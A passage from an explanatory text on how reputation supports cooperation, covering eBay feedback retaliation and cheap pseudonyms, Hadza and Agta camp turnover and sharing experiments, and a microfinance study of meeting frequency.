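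Retaliation could also help a seller clear the record, because it made the buyer more likely to agree that both should withdraw their ratings.

Missing complaints make a clean record much less informative. Suppose a careful seller disappoints one buyer in 20 and a careless seller one in five. If every disappointed buyer complains, the careful seller has a 36% chance of a clean record after 20 sales and the careless one a 1.2% chance, so a clean record is 31 times as likely to come from the careful seller. If only a quarter of disappointed buyers complain, the chances are 78% and 36%, and the ratio falls to about two. These sellers post nothing false about themselves, unlike the players in Lausanne who bought better records.

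The researchers considered two remedies. One was to hide each rating so that neither trader could respond to the other's. The other was to let buyers add a separate rating of the seller, which the seller could not answer. People also return positive ratings, which encourages satisfied traders to report, so removing every chance to respond might make records exaggerate the share of bad deals. The second remedy kept the old mutual ratings alongside the new one.

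Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels tested the remedies in the laboratory, where changing how feedback reached traders made records more accurate, increased trust and made trade more efficient. eBay chose the separate buyer ratings. The researchers' data from the site after the change were preliminary, and eBay altered the system again in 2008, so the evidence that better records improved trade comes mainly from the laboratory.

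### Cheap new names

Better ratings cannot help much if sellers can discard a bad record. An eBay user could register again at any time and start with a score of zero, so buyers had reason to distrust accounts with no record.

Suppose 100 honest sellers and five cheats join a site each month. If everyone registers once, about 5% of the new names belong to cheats. If each cheat registers four times, cheats hold 20 of the 120 new names, or 17%. Buyers can't tell which new names belong to cheats, so they offer less to all new names.

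*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that a large degree of cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established members. A cheat who takes a new name then faces that treatment again, as with the trial period for new partners, but honest newcomers face it too.

The eBay results give a rough idea of how large these dues must be. Suppose a seller saves $10 by shipping worthless cards, then has to start again under a new name and loses the $1.23 premium on each sale until the new name earns it back. Cheating loses money if that takes more than eight sales. Swanson's new names gathered up to 17 positive ratings each during the main experiment, and the prices buyers were willing to pay did not measurably rise. By this estimate, the dues were high enough to deter someone with a single name.

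But a dishonest seller could keep one good name for honest sales and cheat under others. Swanson ran eight identities at once, and no buyer's message suggested that anyone had noticed. The premium on the good name would not deter this, so only the poor terms that buyers offer to new names would limit the gains. Names that are easy to create therefore increase both turnover and uncertainty, because names come and go faster than the people behind them.

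### Camps that change their members but still differ

The Hadza of northern Tanzania offer a test of whether cooperators can stay together when groups keep changing. Around 200 to 300 Hadza still live mainly by hunting and gathering, in camps of about 30 people that move every few weeks. People can join or leave a camp whenever they like.

*Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change* (Smith, Larroucau and colleagues, 2018) reports data collected from 383 people in 56 camps in 2010, 2013, 2014 and 2016. Each adult received four straws of honey and privately decided how many to put in a box. The researchers added three straws for each one in the box, then divided the total equally among the players in the camp. With 12 players, each straw given added four straws to the total but returned only a third of a straw to the giver. People gave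 56% of their honey on average.

In every year, members of the same camp gave more similar amounts than chance would produce. Differences between camps accounted for 24% to 39% of the variation in giving, although on average only 22% of a person's campmates still lived with them at the next visit, one to three years later. Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2010 data, and also that people with social ties to each other tended to give the same amount.

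One possible explanation is that some people are always generous and seek each other out. The researchers could test this explanation because of the repeated visits.

| If generous people stayed generous and chose each other | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| People who gave more at one visit would give more at the next | No relationship (slope 0.00, standard error 0.09) |
| People who gave similar amounts would be more likely to live together later | The odds were almost unchanged (1.01 times as high for each straw closer) |
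| Generous people would keep more of their campmates | They kept slightly fewer (p = 0.057) |

Current campmates' giving predicted a person's giving much better than that person's own past giving did. For each extra straw that campmates gave on average, a person gave about half a straw more. The researchers therefore reject models with fixed cooperative and selfish types. They also reject models in which people choose partners for their stable generosity, because choosing a generous partner is of little use if that person may be selfish next year. They think it more likely that people adapt to the norms of the camp they join or reciprocate what others there do.

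The data do not rule out weaker dispositions, because a single choice among zero to four straws is a rough measure of character and the estimates are compatible with a slope of up to about 0.18. Laboratory studies with Western participants have found small to medium correlations in cooperation over time. Campmates may also have behaved alike because they shared the same luck or food supply, rather than because they influenced each other. In 2013, willingness to gamble with honey also clustered within camps. Giving still clustered after the researchers adjusted for this, but only just more than chance could plausibly explain.

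Because everyone gave in private, the game could not show how people respond to a campmate's known generosity. *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* (Smith, 2019), the lead researcher's dissertation, describes a separate exercise in which 94 people in 12 camps ranked their campmates. In a camp of eight, the estimated average correlation between two people's rankings was only 0.03 for generosity and 0.04 for honesty, compared with 0.23 for men's hunting skill. Two people refused to rank honesty, saying that everyone in their camp was a liar. Hadza campmates thus seem not to agree on who is generous, and in simulations this kind of disagreement badly damaged cooperation. They may disagree because they see different things, or because nobody is consistently generous.

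Some reputations may still follow people from camp to camp. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* reports about six moves a year, but argues that people know the standing of Hadza in neighbouring camps well. This claim rests partly on remarks a researcher heard about foraging skill, which is close to the trait on which Smith found the most agreement. Smith also found that people strongly preferred to live with good hunters and only weakly preferred campmates of good character.

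### Turnover and sharing in the Philippines

In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) tested whether camps with more turnover cooperate less, which the Hadza researchers did not do. They studied the Agta, who forage in the Philippines. They visited camps repeatedly, at least two months apart, and scored each one from 0 (membership had changed completely) to 1 (membership had not changed). Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.79.

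In one game, each player saw photographs of themselves and up to ten campmates, and received tokens worth 125 grams of rice each. There was one fewer token than photographs, so at least one person had to go without. Players kept 63% of the rice on average, but camp averages ranged from 27% to 100%. Among the 183 players in the 11 camps with stability scores, people in more stable camps gave more, with an estimated difference of about 45 percentage points between the least and the most stable camp. In a second game, where players could take rice from others, those in unstable camps took more.

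Records of actual meals fit this pattern. In three of six camps, households mostly gave food to households that gave to them. These camps had an average stability of 0.57, compared with 0.28 in the other three. People in the less stable camps still got food from each other, and Smith, Dyble and colleagues suggest they did so by demanding a share rather than by returning favours.

The more stable camps were also closer to town (a correlation of −0.77 between stability and distance), and distance explained giving in the rice game equally well. Towns have schools, churches, health care and paid work, any of which might change how people share. The researchers argue that these institutions increase sharing by encouraging people to settle, but 11 camps are too few to test this. Selfishness may also cause turnover, if people leave camps where others do not share. *A Friend in Need is a Friend Indeed*,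 which also studies the Agta, finds that need predicted who received food in an experimental game better than any tendency of cooperators to favour each other.

### Meeting every week or every month

Random assignment can rule out such explanations. Feigenberg, Field and Pande (2013), in *The Economic Returns to Social Interaction*, randomly assigned microfinance clients, who take out very small loans, to repayment groups that met weekly or monthly during their first loan. All groups then met equally often during the second loan.

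Nearly two years after the experiment, clients who had started in weekly groups saw each other more often and were more willing to pool risks with members of their first group. They were also a third as likely to default on their second loan. The researchers varied how often clients repaid while keeping meeting frequency the same. Repayment frequency made no difference, which is evidence against the explanation that weekly groups did better because small, frequent payments teach discipline.

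Frequent meetings could help in several ways. Suppose two people have a 5% chance of losing touch each week. The chance that they are still in touch at the next meeting, which plays the role of δ, is 95% if they meet weekly and about 81% if they meet every four weeks. Under the c/b condition, they can sustain favours worth at least 1.05 times their cost if they meet weekly, and at least 1.23 times if they meet every four weeks. People who meet more often also learn more about each other and may come to like each other more. The experiment cannot distinguish between these effects.

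Feigenberg and colleagues varied how often the same people met, not how often new people replaced them, so their results provide little evidence about turnover. *Do group dynamics influence social capital gains among microfinance* notes that the experiment involved new clients, so it is unclear whether members of long-standing groups would gain from continuing to meet.
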